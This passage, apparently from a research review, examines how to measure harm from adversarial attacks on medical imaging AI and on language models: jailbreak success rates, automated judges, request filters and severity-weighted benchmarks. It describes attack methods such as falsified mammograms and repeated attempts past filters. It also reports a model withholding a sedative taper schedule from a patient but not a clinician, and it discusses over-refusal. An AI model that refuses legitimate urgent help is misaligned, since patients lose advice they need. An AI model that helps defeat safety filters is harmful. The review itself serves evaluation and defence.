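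An evaluator can use motives without estimating how common they are. For each plausible attacker, the evaluator finds the attack that this attacker would prefer, given the likely gains and expenses, and measures the harm to patients. In the example, the harm is 50 when the attacker is the clinic and 950 when it is the saboteur. The hospital needs probabilities only when it decides whether a defence is worth its side effects, and even then a rough estimate may be enough. The hardened detector described earlier was worth using only if Attack A was under way more than 21% of the time, and a hospital doesn't need a precise estimate to conclude that sabotage is rarer than that.

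## From a wrong output to actual harm

The harm figures for the two attacks (equivalent to 950 false alarms for Attack A and 50 for Attack B) are based on the assumptions that every bleed the tool fails to flag goes undiagnosed and that every undiagnosed bleed does the same damage. Neither assumption is true in most hospitals. A radiologist may see the bleed anyway, and a trace of blood that needs only monitoring is much less dangerous than a bleed that needs urgent surgery.

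### The chain from scan to patient

An attack harms a patient in stages. The attacker alters the scan, the tool gives a wrong output, a person reads the scan with that output in view, the hospital acts on the reading, and the patient does better or worse as a result. Different measures test different links:

| Link | Measures that test it |
|---|---|
| Altered scan to wrong output | Attack success rate, robust accuracy, certified robustness |
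| Wrong output to wrong reading | Studies of readers with and without the tool |
| Wrong reading to wrong action | Studies of treatment decisions and waiting times |
| Wrong action to injury | Studies of deaths, disability or length of stay |

Cost-weighted error and net benefit also test only the first link. The cost ratio has to account for all the other links, so it must match the event the evaluator is counting. The studies behind the 19-to-1 figure estimate the cost of a bleed that the hospital misses. Applying that cost to every bleed the tool misses assumes that radiologists catch none of them. If clinicians instead set a ratio for the tool's misses, they may already have allowed for the bleeds a radiologist would catch. In that case, discounting the ratio further would count the radiologist's help twice.

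Evidence gets scarcer further along the chain. *Understanding the errors made by artificial intelligence algorithms in histopathology* (Evans and Snead, 2024) describes a scale for imaging tools that puts diagnostic accuracy at level 2, effects on the diagnosis at level 3, treatment decisions at level 4 and patient outcomes at level 5. It cites a review of 100 radiology products approved for sale in Europe. Only 18 had any evidence at level 3 or above, and 64 had no peer-reviewed evidence.

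### Falsified mammograms

Radiologists are a good safeguard against the faint changes studied in most attack research, because they can still see the bleed on a scan that the model calls "clear". In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) tested changes that are harder to catch. They trained a network to remove cancerous tissue from some mammograms and insert it into others, then showed the results to a cancer-detection model and five breast radiologists.

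Before the repainting, the model had correctly classified 44 of 74 images with cancer and 319 of 364 without. Afterwards it missed 42 of those 44 cancers (95.5%) and raised false alarms on 209 of the 319 clear images (65.5%). The paper's headline figure, that the attack fooled the model on 69.1% of these cases, is close to the false-alarm figure because most of the images were clear. It hides the fact that the model missed nearly all the cancers it had previously detected.

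In one sense the model may have been right. If the repainting removed the tumor from the picture, "no cancer" was the correct reading of that picture and no robustness training would have helped, even though the patient still had cancer.

The radiologists looked at 436 images, half of them repainted, and judged whether each was real. They spotted between 29% and 71% of the fakes. Experience didn't predict success, since the reader with 14 years in breast imaging had the lowest score and one with 7 years had the highest. They spotted between 24% and 68% of the more dangerous fakes, where the network had removed a cancer. The readers then studied 100 originals alongside their fakes and tried again on new images. Two clearly improved (from 51% to 65% and from 35% to 51%), but the least experienced reader fell from 44% to 27%, and two readers became worse at recognizing real images.

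Detecting fakes would be harder in ordinary work in one respect, because the readers in this study were looking for fakes and half of the images were fake. The best reader wrongly called about 6% of real mammograms fake. If one image in 1,000 were fake, that reader would raise about 60 false alarms for each fake. On the other hand, radiologists at work can compare a scan with the patient's earlier ones and read the clinical notes. The radiologists also didn't give diagnoses in the study, so it can't show how many patients they would have sent home.

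### Readers misled by the tool

Several studies have measured how diagnoses change when an AI tool is wrong about a genuine image. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), 10 British breast-screening readers interpreted 60 mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. The set included 14 cancers that the tool missed. The median reader caught 71% of these alone and 39% with the tool. Eye-tracking showed that readers also fixated on these images slightly less often with the tool, 0.44 times per second compared with 0.47 alone.

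On the 14 normal cases that the tool wrongly marked, readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39%, although false marks might have been expected to lower it. Readers who had become more reluctant to recall patients in the second round would have produced both this rise and the 32-point drop. All readers used the tool second, so the design can't rule this out, and the tool may have caused only part of the drop. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* quotes the researchers' advice that vendors should focus on reducing missed cancers, since readers may dismiss false alarms. Marks do take time, however, with median reading time rising from 25 seconds for cases with no marks to 34 seconds for cases with four or more.

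Other experiments found effects of very different sizes. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were always right, to build trust. An attacker could imitate this by leaving most scans unaltered. By contrast, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* found that wrong feedback lowered accuracy on X-rays by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 among students.

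False alarms can mislead readers too. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of scans unremarkable when reading alone, but only 23.3% when the tool marked a false aneurysm. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% unremarkable in both cases.

People don't always defer to a machine. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* studied second readers checking a first opinion. When the first opinion was wrong, their odds of reaching the right final decision were about twice as high if it came from an AI system as if it came from a colleague. Overall accuracy was still lower with AI as first reader (80.8% against 85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms at the threshold the researchers chose.

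For the bleed detector, this range matters more than the exact cost ratio. Suppose a radiologist reads every scan, and losing a flag lowers the chance of spotting a bleed by 32 percentage points. Attack A then causes 16 extra undiagnosed bleeds instead of 50. With a drop of 5 points it causes two or three, and with a drop of 60 points it causes 30. If one undiagnosed bleed counts as much as 19 false alarms, Attack A's harm is equivalent to between about 48 and 570 false alarms. Attack B adds 50 false alarms, so the two attacks do about the same harm if radiologists are hard to mislead.

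None of these experiments involved an attack, and a tool's natural mistakes probably differ from the ones an attacker would cause. Tools tend to miss faint or unusual findings, which are also hard for people to spot. An attacker could make the tool miss a large bleed that any radiologist would notice, and then the drop might be small. Only a reader study using attacked outputs could settle this.

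### Second opinions, reordered lists and unread scans

How much a wrong output matters also depends on the job the hospital gives the tool. Yun, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Deep learning based automatic detection algorithm for acute intracranial haemorrhage*, tested a bleed detector as a second opinion. Nine doctors read old scans from 296 patients, and nobody's treatment depended on the answers, although the paper's subtitle calls the study a "pivotal randomized clinical trial". The doctors' accuracy rose from 94.7% without the tool to 97.0% with it. Doctors who weren't radiologists gained the most, and the gain for specialists in brain imaging was too small to be statistically significant.

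On one scan, six of the nine doctors missed a small bleed when they read alone, and all six corrected themselves after seeing the tool's mark. If an attacker removed that mark, most of them would probably miss the bleed again. On another scan, the tool mistook an artefact from the skull for blood. Three doctors had made the same mistake unaided, and three more made it after seeing the tool's output.

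A larger study, *Artificial intelligence-assisted reader evaluation in acute CT head interpretation (AI-REACT)* (Novak, Shah and colleagues, 2026), found a trade-off when 30 emergency doctors, radiologists and radiographers read 150 head scans with and without an AI tool. With the tool, their sensitivity for bleeds rose from 84.6% to 91.6%. For all critical abnormalities, sensitivity rose from 82.8% to 89.7%, but specificity fell from 84.5% to 78.9%. If 10% of scans were abnormal, readers using the tool would catch about 7 more abnormalities and raise about 50 more false alarms per 1,000 scans. That is worthwhile if missing an abnormality is more than about 7 times as harmful as a false alarm. These false alarms are people's final readings, so they may lead to treatment or further tests, which are more serious than losing a few minutes of a radiologist's time.

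Results from working hospitals are less encouraging. Radiology Business' *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times* reports a prospective study of nearly 10,000 head scans at one hospital. Radiologists detected bleeds less accurately with the AI tool than without it, and reports on scans with bleeds took longer. An attack can't reduce the benefit of a tool that has none in normal use, but it can still mislead people.

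Many bleed detectors are meant to change the order in which radiologists read scans. *The impact on clinical outcomes after 1 year of implementation* describes a hospital where radiologists used to read scans in order of arrival. After the hospital installed a detector, they received an alert for each suspected bleed and could read that scan first. Hiding a bleed from such a system delays the diagnosis but doesn't necessarily prevent it.

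The length of the delay depends on the queue. *Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence for Abnormality Detection in High-volume Neuroimaging* covers two studies. In one, the median wait for a report on non-urgent scans that the tool flagged fell from 512 minutes to 19, so a successful attack could delay a patient's report by about eight hours. In the other, the average wait for outpatients fell from 674 minutes to 70. Emergency patients saw no significant change because their scans already have priority, so an attack on the queue might delay their reports very little.

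Shorter waits should help patients, but the evidence that they do is weak. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* reports that the average stay for patients with brain bleeds at one hospital fell from 10.92 days to 9.62 after it introduced a detector. Other changes at the hospital over the same period could also explain the drop.

When an AI system clears scans that no radiologist reads, there is no human check on its errors. Imaging Technology News (2025) reports that radiologists caught 88.6% of cancers on screening mammograms, while an AI system working alone caught 74.4%. Of the scans called negative, 99.9% were free of cancer for the radiologists and 99.8% for the AI system. The AI system missed more than twice as many cancers, but these two percentages are nearly equal because cancer is rare in screening. Counting the system's intermediate-risk cases as positive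 raised the share of cancers it caught to 94.0%, but also meant recalling 41.8% of the women.

Attack A therefore has three quite different results, depending on how the hospital uses the bleed detector:

| Use of the tool | What happens to the 50 hidden bleeds | Extra undiagnosed bleeds |
|---|---|---|
| Second opinion on every scan | Radiologists read the scans without a flag | 16 (range 2 to 30) |
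| Reordering the list | Radiologists read the scans later | 0, but up to 50 delays |
| Clearing unflagged scans | Nobody reads the scans | 50 |

The zero in the middle row holds only if radiologists read the unflagged part of the list as carefully as the rest. In the study with the 19-minute wait, they didn't know that a tool had reordered the list. If they do know, some of the losses in the first row are added to the delays.

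### Mild and severe misses

A bleed may do little damage even if everybody misses it. *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool for Post-Traumatic Intracranial Hemorrhage* (Mabit, Lepoittevin and colleagues, 2025) tested a detector on 682 head scans from a French trauma center. The detector missed 11 of 98 bleeds and raised 46 false alarms, for a sensitivity of 88.8% and a specificity of 92.1%, close to the figures assumed for the running example. A neuroradiologist and a neurosurgeon graded the 11 missed bleeds on NIRIS, a scale of severity and likely clinical consequences. Ten were grade 1, and the other was grade 2, in an 83-year-old who spent four days under observation and needed no procedure. Two of the grade 1 patients died in hospital, one of a massive ischemic stroke (a blocked artery, not a bleed) and one of a lung complication of COVID-19.

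If each miss counted as 19 false alarms, those 11 misses would equal 209 false alarms, which looks far too high. But the low grades don't prove that missing the bleeds would have been safe. Radiologists also read these scans, and the 83-year-old was under observation because somebody had found the bleed.

Some misses no longer count as misses when the evaluator counts patients instead of images. Evans and Snead describe a test of Paige Prostate, a tool that looks for cancer in thin cores of prostate tissue. It missed cancer in five cores, each from a different patient. In four of these patients, the tool detected cancer in another core, and doctors were already monitoring the fifth for a small known cancer. Human mistakes show a similar pattern. In a review of biopsies from 3,251 patients, also cited by Evans and Snead, pathologists had missed 87 lesions. Finding them would definitely have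 changed the care of 15 patients and possibly that of another 17.

Cancer in a second core protects a patient against a random error, but an attacker with access to the whole set of slides would alter every core that shows cancer. If each alteration succeeded 90% of the time and successes were independent, the attacker would hide a cancer present in three cores 73% of the time. Successes on the same patient probably aren't independent, because the attacker uses the same method against the same model, so the true figure could be higher.

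An attacker can also choose severe cases. Suppose that 30 of the 90 bleeds the detector normally catches are severe and 60 are mild, and that a missed severe bleed counts as 49 false alarms and a missed mild one as 4 (these weights are invented). The average over the 90 is exactly 19, so an evaluator who used the single ratio would notice nothing unusual.

| Bleeds hidden in Attack A | Harm at 19 to 1 | Harm with two grades |
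|---|---|---|
| 50 at random | 950 | 950 on average |
| 50 mild | 950 | 200 |
| 30 severe and 20 mild | 950 | 1,550 |

If the 10 bleeds that the tool misses without an attack are all mild, as nearly all were in the French study, they count as 40 instead of 190. An average ratio can therefore overstate the harm of everyday errors and understate the harm of an attack by someone who knows which bleeds are dangerous. Severe bleeds are often large, however, and if the detector gives them higher scores, they will be harder to push below the threshold. An evaluator can check this by reporting the attack's success separately for each grade.

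With more than two possible diagnoses, severity also depends on which wrong label the patient gets. Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification* that robustness tests should account for the risk from each successful attack. They suggest that confusing two diseases matters less if the diseases have similar treatments, belong to the same family, or often occur together. They reviewed 16 earlier studies of attacks on chest X-ray models and found that most reported accuracy, AUC or attack success rate, and only one listed a confusion matrix among its measures.

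Their three criteria can conflict. Two kinds of lung nodule belong to the same family, but one may need surgery and the other no treatment. Treatment is the best guide of the three because a wrong label affects the patient through the treatment it leads to. Ghamizi and colleagues also propose k-accuracy, the overlap between a model's top k labels and the k labels that experts consider most likely. This allows for patients with several diseases and for experts who disagree. But it weights all k labels equally, so omitting a collapsed lung from a list of three lowers the score no more than omitting a harmless scar.

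### Attacks on generated reports

Some newer systems write a whole radiology report, so an attacker can change one sentence and leave the rest accurate. Irshad, Kim and Kim (2026), in *No Evidence of Disease*, define a clinically risky attack as a realistic change to a chest CT report that omits a high-risk finding, such as a nodule or lesion, or invents one. Their attack, which alters both the scan and the accompanying text prompt, caused both kinds of error in two leading report generators.

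Defining the target this way excludes successful attacks that don't matter to a patient, such as rewording a normal finding. Irshad and colleagues write that the models can be deceived into "producing harmful clinical decisions", but this leaves out several steps between the model's output and the decision. A report that omits a nodule leads to a missed diagnosis only if the doctor who signs it doesn't notice the nodule on the scan.

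Measuring the harm from such attacks also requires a baseline, because report generators make many serious errors even without an attack. *RadMatch* (2026) counted clinically significant errors in reports by 13 CT models that were not under attack, and compared the counts with those for a fixed template. On CT-RATE, a public set of chest scans, the template had 2.11 significant errors per report. Only two models did better, with 1.67 and 1.91. The template serves as a baseline here, as treat all and treat none do for a yes-or-no tool.

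One of those models, CT-CHAT, reported atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) in 57% of the scans whose reference reports mentioned it and in 49% of those whose reference reports didn't. An attacker trying to insert a false atelectasis finding could therefore claim a 49% success rate without altering the scans. A fair measure counts only the findings that appear or disappear because of the attack.

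Making fewer errors doesn't necessarily mean causing less harm, either. In *Evaluating the diagnostic accuracy of vision language models for neuroradiological image interpretation* (Meddeb, Rangus and colleagues, 2025), experts judged whether each diagnosis by five general-purpose AI models could delay treatment, misdirect it or lead to unnecessary care. OpenAI o1 ranked second in accuracy (27%), but 37% of its answers were judged potentially harmful. Llama 3.2 was less accurate (24%), but fewer of its answers were judged potentially harmful (30%). Much stronger models have since replaced these, so the scores are out of date, but the difference in ranking shows why an evaluator needs to measure both accuracy and harm.

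### A stop sign seen in time

Self-driving cars have a similar chain, with software in place of the radiologist. A camera system checks for stop signs many times a second, and a planner decides when to brake. A sticker on the sign can defeat the detector in most frames without changing how the car drives.

Suppose a car traveling at 50 km/h can recognize a stop sign from 60 metres away and needs 32 metres to brake gently. That leaves 28 metres, or about two seconds, to detect the sign. At 20 frames a second, the camera captures about 40 frames in that time. If a sticker hides the sign in 36 of them, the attack success rate is 90%. But if the planner brakes after any three detections, the four remaining frames are enough for the car to stop normally.

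An attack with a lower success rate could be far more dangerous. Suppose a test covers 100 frames, including many from so far away that the planner ignores the sign, and a second sticker works only in the 40 frames where the planner acts on it. Its success rate is 40%, and the car doesn't brake in time to stop gently. A whole-vehicle test, in a simulator or on a closed track, would record how often the car stops at the line and would rank the two stickers correctly. The test also needs to include traffic, because running a stop sign injures someone only if another road user is in the way.

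### Refinements worth their assumptions

Counting by patient takes little extra work. The evaluator has to know which images belong to the same person, which a hospital already knows, and which of those images the attacker can reach. Any test on tissue cores, repeated scans or several views of one breast should count by patient.

Two or three grades of severity are also useful, mainly because an attacker can target the worst cases. Clinicians need time to grade the cases, but nobody has to agree right away on how to weight the grades. A report that an attack hid 30 severe bleeds and 20 mild ones is already useful, and readers can apply their own weights. Finer scales add less because experts would disagree about many of the grades.

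Simulating the workflow requires more inputs: arrival times, reading speeds, staffing and a rule for how people respond to a wrong output. It is worth doing when the tool reorders a list or when staff have little time to spare, because one altered scan then affects other patients. For a tool that clears scans without anyone reading them, the output-level count of hidden bleeds is already close to the right answer. For a tool that gives a second opinion, a simulation's result would mostly reflect what the evaluator assumed about readers, and the published drops of 5 to 60 points are too far apart to support a single figure. It is better to calculate the harm at both ends of that range, or to run a small reader study with the attacked outputs on old scans, where no patient is at risk.

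The last link, from a wrong action to an injury, will have to stay part of the cost ratio, because no ethics committee would let researchers measure it by hiding bleeds from real patients' doctors and counting the deaths.

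## Attack success and graded harm in language models

A bleed detector has one right answer for every scan, but a chatbot can respond to a dangerous request by refusing, giving vague advice, inventing instructions that don't work, or providing real help. Researchers usually reduce these outcomes to a single number, the attack success rate. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, which means testing a model by trying to make it produce harmful outputs, and found that 66 of them (86.8%) reported attack success rate.

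The attack success rate has the same weakness as accuracy, because it counts every success equally, whether the model wrote an insult or explained how to build a weapon. It also ignores false alarms, which for a language model are over-refusals, where it turns down a harmless request. A model that refused everything would have a perfect attack success rate of zero, just as the tool that never flagged a scan had the highest robust accuracy. Only three of the 76 papers also evaluated utility.

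### Four quantities in one rate

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show how much the attack success rate depends on the way researchers measure it. A jailbreak is an attack that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. They ran eight attacks on three small models with 50 harmful requests and judged the responses in three ways. One was keyword matching, which counted a response as a success if it contained no phrase from a list of typical refusals. In a stricter method, another language model graded how specific and convincing each answer was.

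One family of attacks succeeded 96.0% of the time by keyword matching, the highest rate of the eight, but 2.7% of the time under the stricter judge, the lowest. The researchers read 50 final responses from one of the models and found that 31 restated the request instead of answering it.

Measured success also depends on the number of attempts. An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of working at least once in 90 independent tries. In one comparison, an attack's success rate was 32 percentage points higher than its rival's, but 50 points lower after the researchers changed the number of responses each was allowed and the search method of one. They also sent one model each original request 100 times without an attack. Keyword matching gave a success rate of 100%, the stricter judge gave 50%, and the researchers' own informal reading gave about 42%.

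Nguyen and colleagues conclude that attack success rate combines how far the model complied, how severe the output was, what resources the attacker used, and how sensitive the result is to the settings. The models were small and the researchers had not validated the stricter judge, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about current systems. But a gap of 93 points between two readings of one experiment is far too large to attribute to a small sample.

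Judges can score identical text differently. Wan and colleagues applied eight automated judges to the same 1,040 responses, and the overall attack success rate for Llama 3 ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% depending on the judge. One judge rated Llama 2 as more vulnerable than Llama 3 (4.4% against 1.9%), while another rated it as less vulnerable (3.5% against 7.7%). A human annotator found little difference between the two models (4.2% against 5.0%).

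Some of these disagreements are errors, but others reflect different ideas of success. In one example, a model asked for fake news wrote an obvious joke about a pizza-powered Tesla and added that it was false. The model complied, in a sense, but the result could not harm anyone. Only five of the 76 papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none.

### Conditions for comparing two rates

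*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) sets out two conditions that together make a comparison between two rates meaningful. The rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and each rate must measure its quantity accurately (measurement validity).

They explain coherence with the example of a medical trial. A trial can't show that a new drug is better by comparing two-year survival on it with three-year survival on the old one. They found the same flaw in a published comparison of two attacks, which scored 89% and 31%. The researchers who ran it had counted the best of 392 responses per request for the first attack, but only a single response for the second. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries.

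Validity can fail because of the requests. One benchmark's "harmful" requests included a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully, which a model can answer without hurting anyone. It can also fail because of the judge:

$$\text{expected rate} = \text{sensitivity} \times \text{true rate} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{true rate})$$

A judge's sensitivity is the share of successful attacks it labels as successes, and its specificity is the share of failed attacks it labels as failures. Suppose that attacks on two models each succeed half the time, and that the judge is 80% accurate on both. If its sensitivity is 90% and its specificity 70% on the first model, the measured success rate is 60%. If its sensitivity is 76% and its specificity 84% on the second, the measured rate is 46%. The second model looks 14 points safer although the two are equally vulnerable,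 and checking the judge's accuracy would not reveal the problem because it is the same for both.

Two rates that meet both conditions are comparable as counts. The successes behind them may still differ greatly in the harm they could do.

### Three medical benchmarks

Researchers have tried several ways to grade that harm in medicine. Of the three described here, only CARES involves an adversary, but an evaluator could apply the severity scales from NOHARM and IatroBench to a model under attack.

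*CARES* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 18,000 medical prompts at four levels of harm, from harmless to severe. Some prompts are direct, and others disguise the same request. A language model classifies each response as an acceptance, a refusal or a cautious answer in between. The Safety Score is the average number of points per response. For a harmless request, only acceptance earns a point. For a harmful one, refusal earns a point, acceptance earns nothing, and a cautious answer earns a full point if the harm is mild, half a point if it is moderate and nothing if it is severe.

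Safety Scores dropped on the disguised prompts across the models tested. Levels 0 and 3 were the hardest, and the researchers suggest that disguise makes harmless requests look suspicious and harmful ones look innocent. If so, the same rewording can cause both false alarms and missed cases.

Unlike attack success rate, the score penalizes over-refusal, but severity affects only the points for a cautious response. A model loses one point for fully accepting a harmful request, whether mild or severe, and one point for refusing a harmless one, so missed cases and false alarms count equally. The researchers generated equal numbers of base prompts at each level. If those proportions held in the final set, a model that refused everything would score 0.75.

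In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) examine the harm that ordinary medical advice could do. They built 100 cases, with 1,000 variants, from real questions that doctors had sent to specialists. Physicians rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, by how much harm would result from wrongly taking or omitting each one. Advice from 20 language models and four clinical AI tools could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors, and a test that checks only for dangerous statements would miss nearly all of these omissions.

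Every system tested did better than the benchmark's default strategy of doing nothing, which had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. These harm rates are upper-end figures because they assume that a doctor follows the advice as a complete plan, and because the automated grader often counted an action as omitted if the model only implied it.

NOHARM weights mild, moderate and severe harms at 1, 8 and 24. Wu and colleagues chose these weights because they kept the ranking of models stable, so they are useful for ranking but are not evidence that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one. All models performed worse on variants that changed details that shouldn't affect the advice, but nobody chose the changes to cause harm. An evaluator could measure an attack by letting an adversary alter the case notes and counting the additional severe errors.

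*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) focuses on the harm from withheld advice. It has 60 scenarios and scores harmful statements from 0 to 3 and harmful omissions from 0 to 4. Each scenario is weighted by urgency, from 1 where caution is right to 4 for most emergencies. In one scenario, a patient who has taken a sedative for three years has ten days' supply left, and no doctor will prescribe more for six weeks. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures. In all five graded responses, Claude Opus declined to give the patient a schedule for reducing the dose, although it warned of the danger and suggested ways to get an emergency prescription. When a psychiatrist appeared to be asking about the same situation, it provided a schedule all five times.

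Across five models, omission harm was 0.38 points higher for patients than for doctors, or 0.22 points when scored by a separate judge. The two versions of each scenario differ in wording and detail as well as in who is asking, and Gringras wrote the scenarios to put safety and helpfulness in conflict, so the gap doesn't measure how often this difference occurs in ordinary use. Claude Opus graded its own answers in the main evaluation. Under the separate judge, Claude Opus's gap was only 0.06, so the sedative example is a poor guide to that model's general behaviour.

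The judges disagreed even more about individual responses. Of 551 responses that the main evaluation scored as harmful omissions, the separate judge gave 477 (86.6%) a score of zero. Two physicians who used the same rubric agreed with the separate judge about as well as with each other, so a better judge wouldn't resolve the disagreement. The rubric treats a refusal as nearly harmless if it refers the patient to help they can actually get, and people can reasonably disagree about that rule.

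Gringras objects that ordinary tests of over-refusal treat refusing to tell a joke the same as refusing to assess a patient in an emergency. Unwarranted refusals also need to be graded by severity, because some can be fatal.

### Net benefit for a request filter

Many chatbots have a filter that blocks harmful requests before the model answers them. The filter's decision is yes or no, so net benefit applies directly. Suppose that 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, and that the filter catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones. Suppose also that the threshold probability is 1%, which means that letting one harmful request through is as bad as wrongly blocking 99 harmless ones.

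Of a million requests, 1,000 are harmful. The filter blocks 900 of them along with 9,990 harmless ones, and correctly lets 989,010 harmless requests through. An attack that halves the catch rate leaves 450 harmful requests blocked:

$$\text{accuracy: } \frac{900 + 989{,}010}{1{,}000{,}000} = 98.991\% \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{450 + 989{,}010}{1{,}000{,}000} = 98.946\%$$

$$\text{net benefit: } \frac{900 - 9{,}990/99}{1{,}000{,}000} = 0.000799 \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{450 - 9{,}990/99}{1{,}000{,}000} = 0.000349$$

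Accuracy falls by 0.045 percentage points and net benefit by about 56%. The drop in accuracy is tiny because harmful requests are rare. Allowing every request would be 99.9% accurate, which is higher than the filter's accuracy even without an attack.

Attack success rate does register this attack. The share of harmful requests that get through rises from 10% to 55%. But it can still favour the wrong filter. Suppose a stricter filter catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 5% of harmless ones, and the same kind of attack halves its catch rate too:

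| | Harmful requests let through | Harmless requests blocked | Net benefit per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original filter, no attack | 10% | 1% | 799 |
| Original filter, attacked | 55% | 1% | 349 |
| Stricter filter, no attack | 1% | 5% | 485 |
| Stricter filter, attacked | 50.5% | 5% | −10 |
| Block everything | 0% | 100% | −9,091 |
| Allow everything | 100% | 0% | 0 |

With or without the attack, the stricter filter lets through fewer harmful requests than the original filter but has a lower net benefit. Under attack, it is slightly worse than having no filter. The original filter remains worth using until its catch rate falls to about 10%.

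Real filters can lose more than half of their catch rate. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes a detector with its cut-off set to flag about 1% of safe prompts. On a different collection of prompts, it flagged only 0.2% of the safe ones and caught 3% of the harmful ones, whereas the best cut-off would have caught 25%. A filter with those rates would have a net benefit of about 10 per million in the example, hardly better than allowing everything. Catch rates also go out of date, and *Confidently Wrong* (2026) cites studies in which the miss rates of filters in use rose over months as attacks changed.

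### Where the comparison with a bleed detector fails

Each bleed affects one patient, which limits how much worse one miss can be than another, but harmful requests have no such limit. Suppose 999 of the 1,000 harmful requests each do as much harm as 50 wrongly blocked requests, and the last does as much as 49,050. The average is still 99, so the net benefit calculation doesn't change. But an attack that gets only the worst request past the filter raises the share of harmful requests let through from 10% to just 10.1%, and does more than twice as much harm as an attack that gets 450 of the others through.

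A test set of a few hundred requests would probably not contain the most harmful one, and a graded scale with a fixed maximum can't represent its severity. *Expected Harm* (Chen, Tam and colleagues, 2026) scores severity from 1 to 5 and multiplies it by the likelihood that a user could carry out the harmful act. On that severity scale, a catastrophe counts only five times as much as the mildest harm. The tail of severe harms may also grow as models improve. In *HarmProfile*, a collection of harmful outputs from leading models, harmfulness increases with capability, so the same attack success rate could mean more harm in a newer model.

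A successful attack on a chatbot is also easy to reuse. A wording that gets past a filter may work for many other requests, and its inventor can post it online, whereas an altered scan deceives the detector about one patient. Net benefit counts the wording's first success as one missed case. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) instead estimates how many dollars an attacker would spend to find a method that works on a set share of the harmful requests in a subject area. This describes the defender's problem better, but it measures the attacker's costs and leaves out the harm to victims.

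Attackers can also try again. With a 90% catch rate, someone who makes ten independent attempts has a 65% chance of getting at least one through. For determined attackers, it may make more sense to count people than requests, just as a hospital should count patients rather than images.

The prevalence of 1 in 1,000 is an assumption, and the results depend heavily on it. If 1 request in 100 were harmful, the same attack would reduce net benefit by about 51%. At 1 in 10,000, the filter would be worse than no filter even without an attack, because its false alarms would outweigh the 90 harmful requests it caught per million. Without an attack, the filter breaks even at about 1 in 8,900. Prevalence is hard to estimate because a company sees what its filter blocks but can't easily count the harmful requests it misses, and attackers decide how many to send.

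Benchmarks don't fill this gap, because researchers choose the requests. *Expected Harm* rated how hard it would be to act on harmful requests, from 1 (very easy) to 5. Requests in two large collections of real conversations averaged 1.35 and 1.13, and those in four common benchmarks averaged about 1.5 times as much. The benchmarks therefore over-represent requests that few people could carry out. Models refused these more reliably than the easy requests that users actually make, so a benchmark can make a model look safer than it is in everyday use.

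The consequences of a model's answer are even harder to predict than a radiologist's response to a missing flag. The user may lack the skill or equipment to follow the instructions, or may never have meant to, and the instructions may be wrong. *Confusion is the Final Barrier* (Yan, Sun and colleagues) raises the concern that in many attacks counted as successes, one model made up dangerous-sounding content and another judged it to be real. The same advice can also be harmless to one person and dangerous to another, so *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues, 2026) tests models with user profiles of varying vulnerability.

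For the bleed detector, an evaluator can include these later steps in the cost ratio because studies have followed patients with missed bleeds. Nobody has comparable records of what people did with a chatbot's answers, so the 1% threshold in the filter example has much weaker support than the 5% threshold used for head scans.

### One score or separate parts

A company choosing between two filters has to rank them, so if an evaluation reports six numbers, somebody must weigh them against each other, often without saying how. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) makes the weighing explicit. For each way of misusing a model, it multiplies the expected number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the average harm per success. It then subtracts the harm that would have happened without AI and adds up the results. This calculation keeps a high success rate from causing alarm when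 hardly anyone would attempt the attack, and it can justify attention to a rare success that would do enormous harm.

A single score can be misleading because very different models can receive the same one. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, calculates expected harm by multiplying the share of dangerous questions a model answers by the average severity of its answers. GPT-3.5 answered every question with an average severity of 69.6, so its expected harm was also 69.6. DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused 10.5% of the questions, but its answers to the rest had an average severity of 77.1, giving an expected harm of 69.0. An attack that overcame all refusals would leave GPT-3.5's score at 69.6 but raise DeepSeek-V4-Pro's to 77.1 if the newly released answers were as severe as the others.

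The combined score also depends on decisions it doesn't show, such as how to count empty responses, which some models returned for certain questions. In the *FUSE* results, Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest expected harm (58.3) when empty responses counted as safe, but 73.0 when only explicit refusals did.

Averaging across kinds of harm can hide a serious problem. In *No-Harm-Jury*, Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa (2026) had five language models score medical answers for seven kinds of harm, such as false information and loss of privacy. No attacker was involved. False information has the largest weight, 25%, so an answer that gets the worst possible score for it but has no other fault gets a combined score of only 0.25 out of 1. To avoid missing such answers, Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa call an answer critical if any one kind of harm reaches 0.4, and they report this verdict alongside the combined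 score. They chose the weights themselves and recommend that doctors and ethicists check them.

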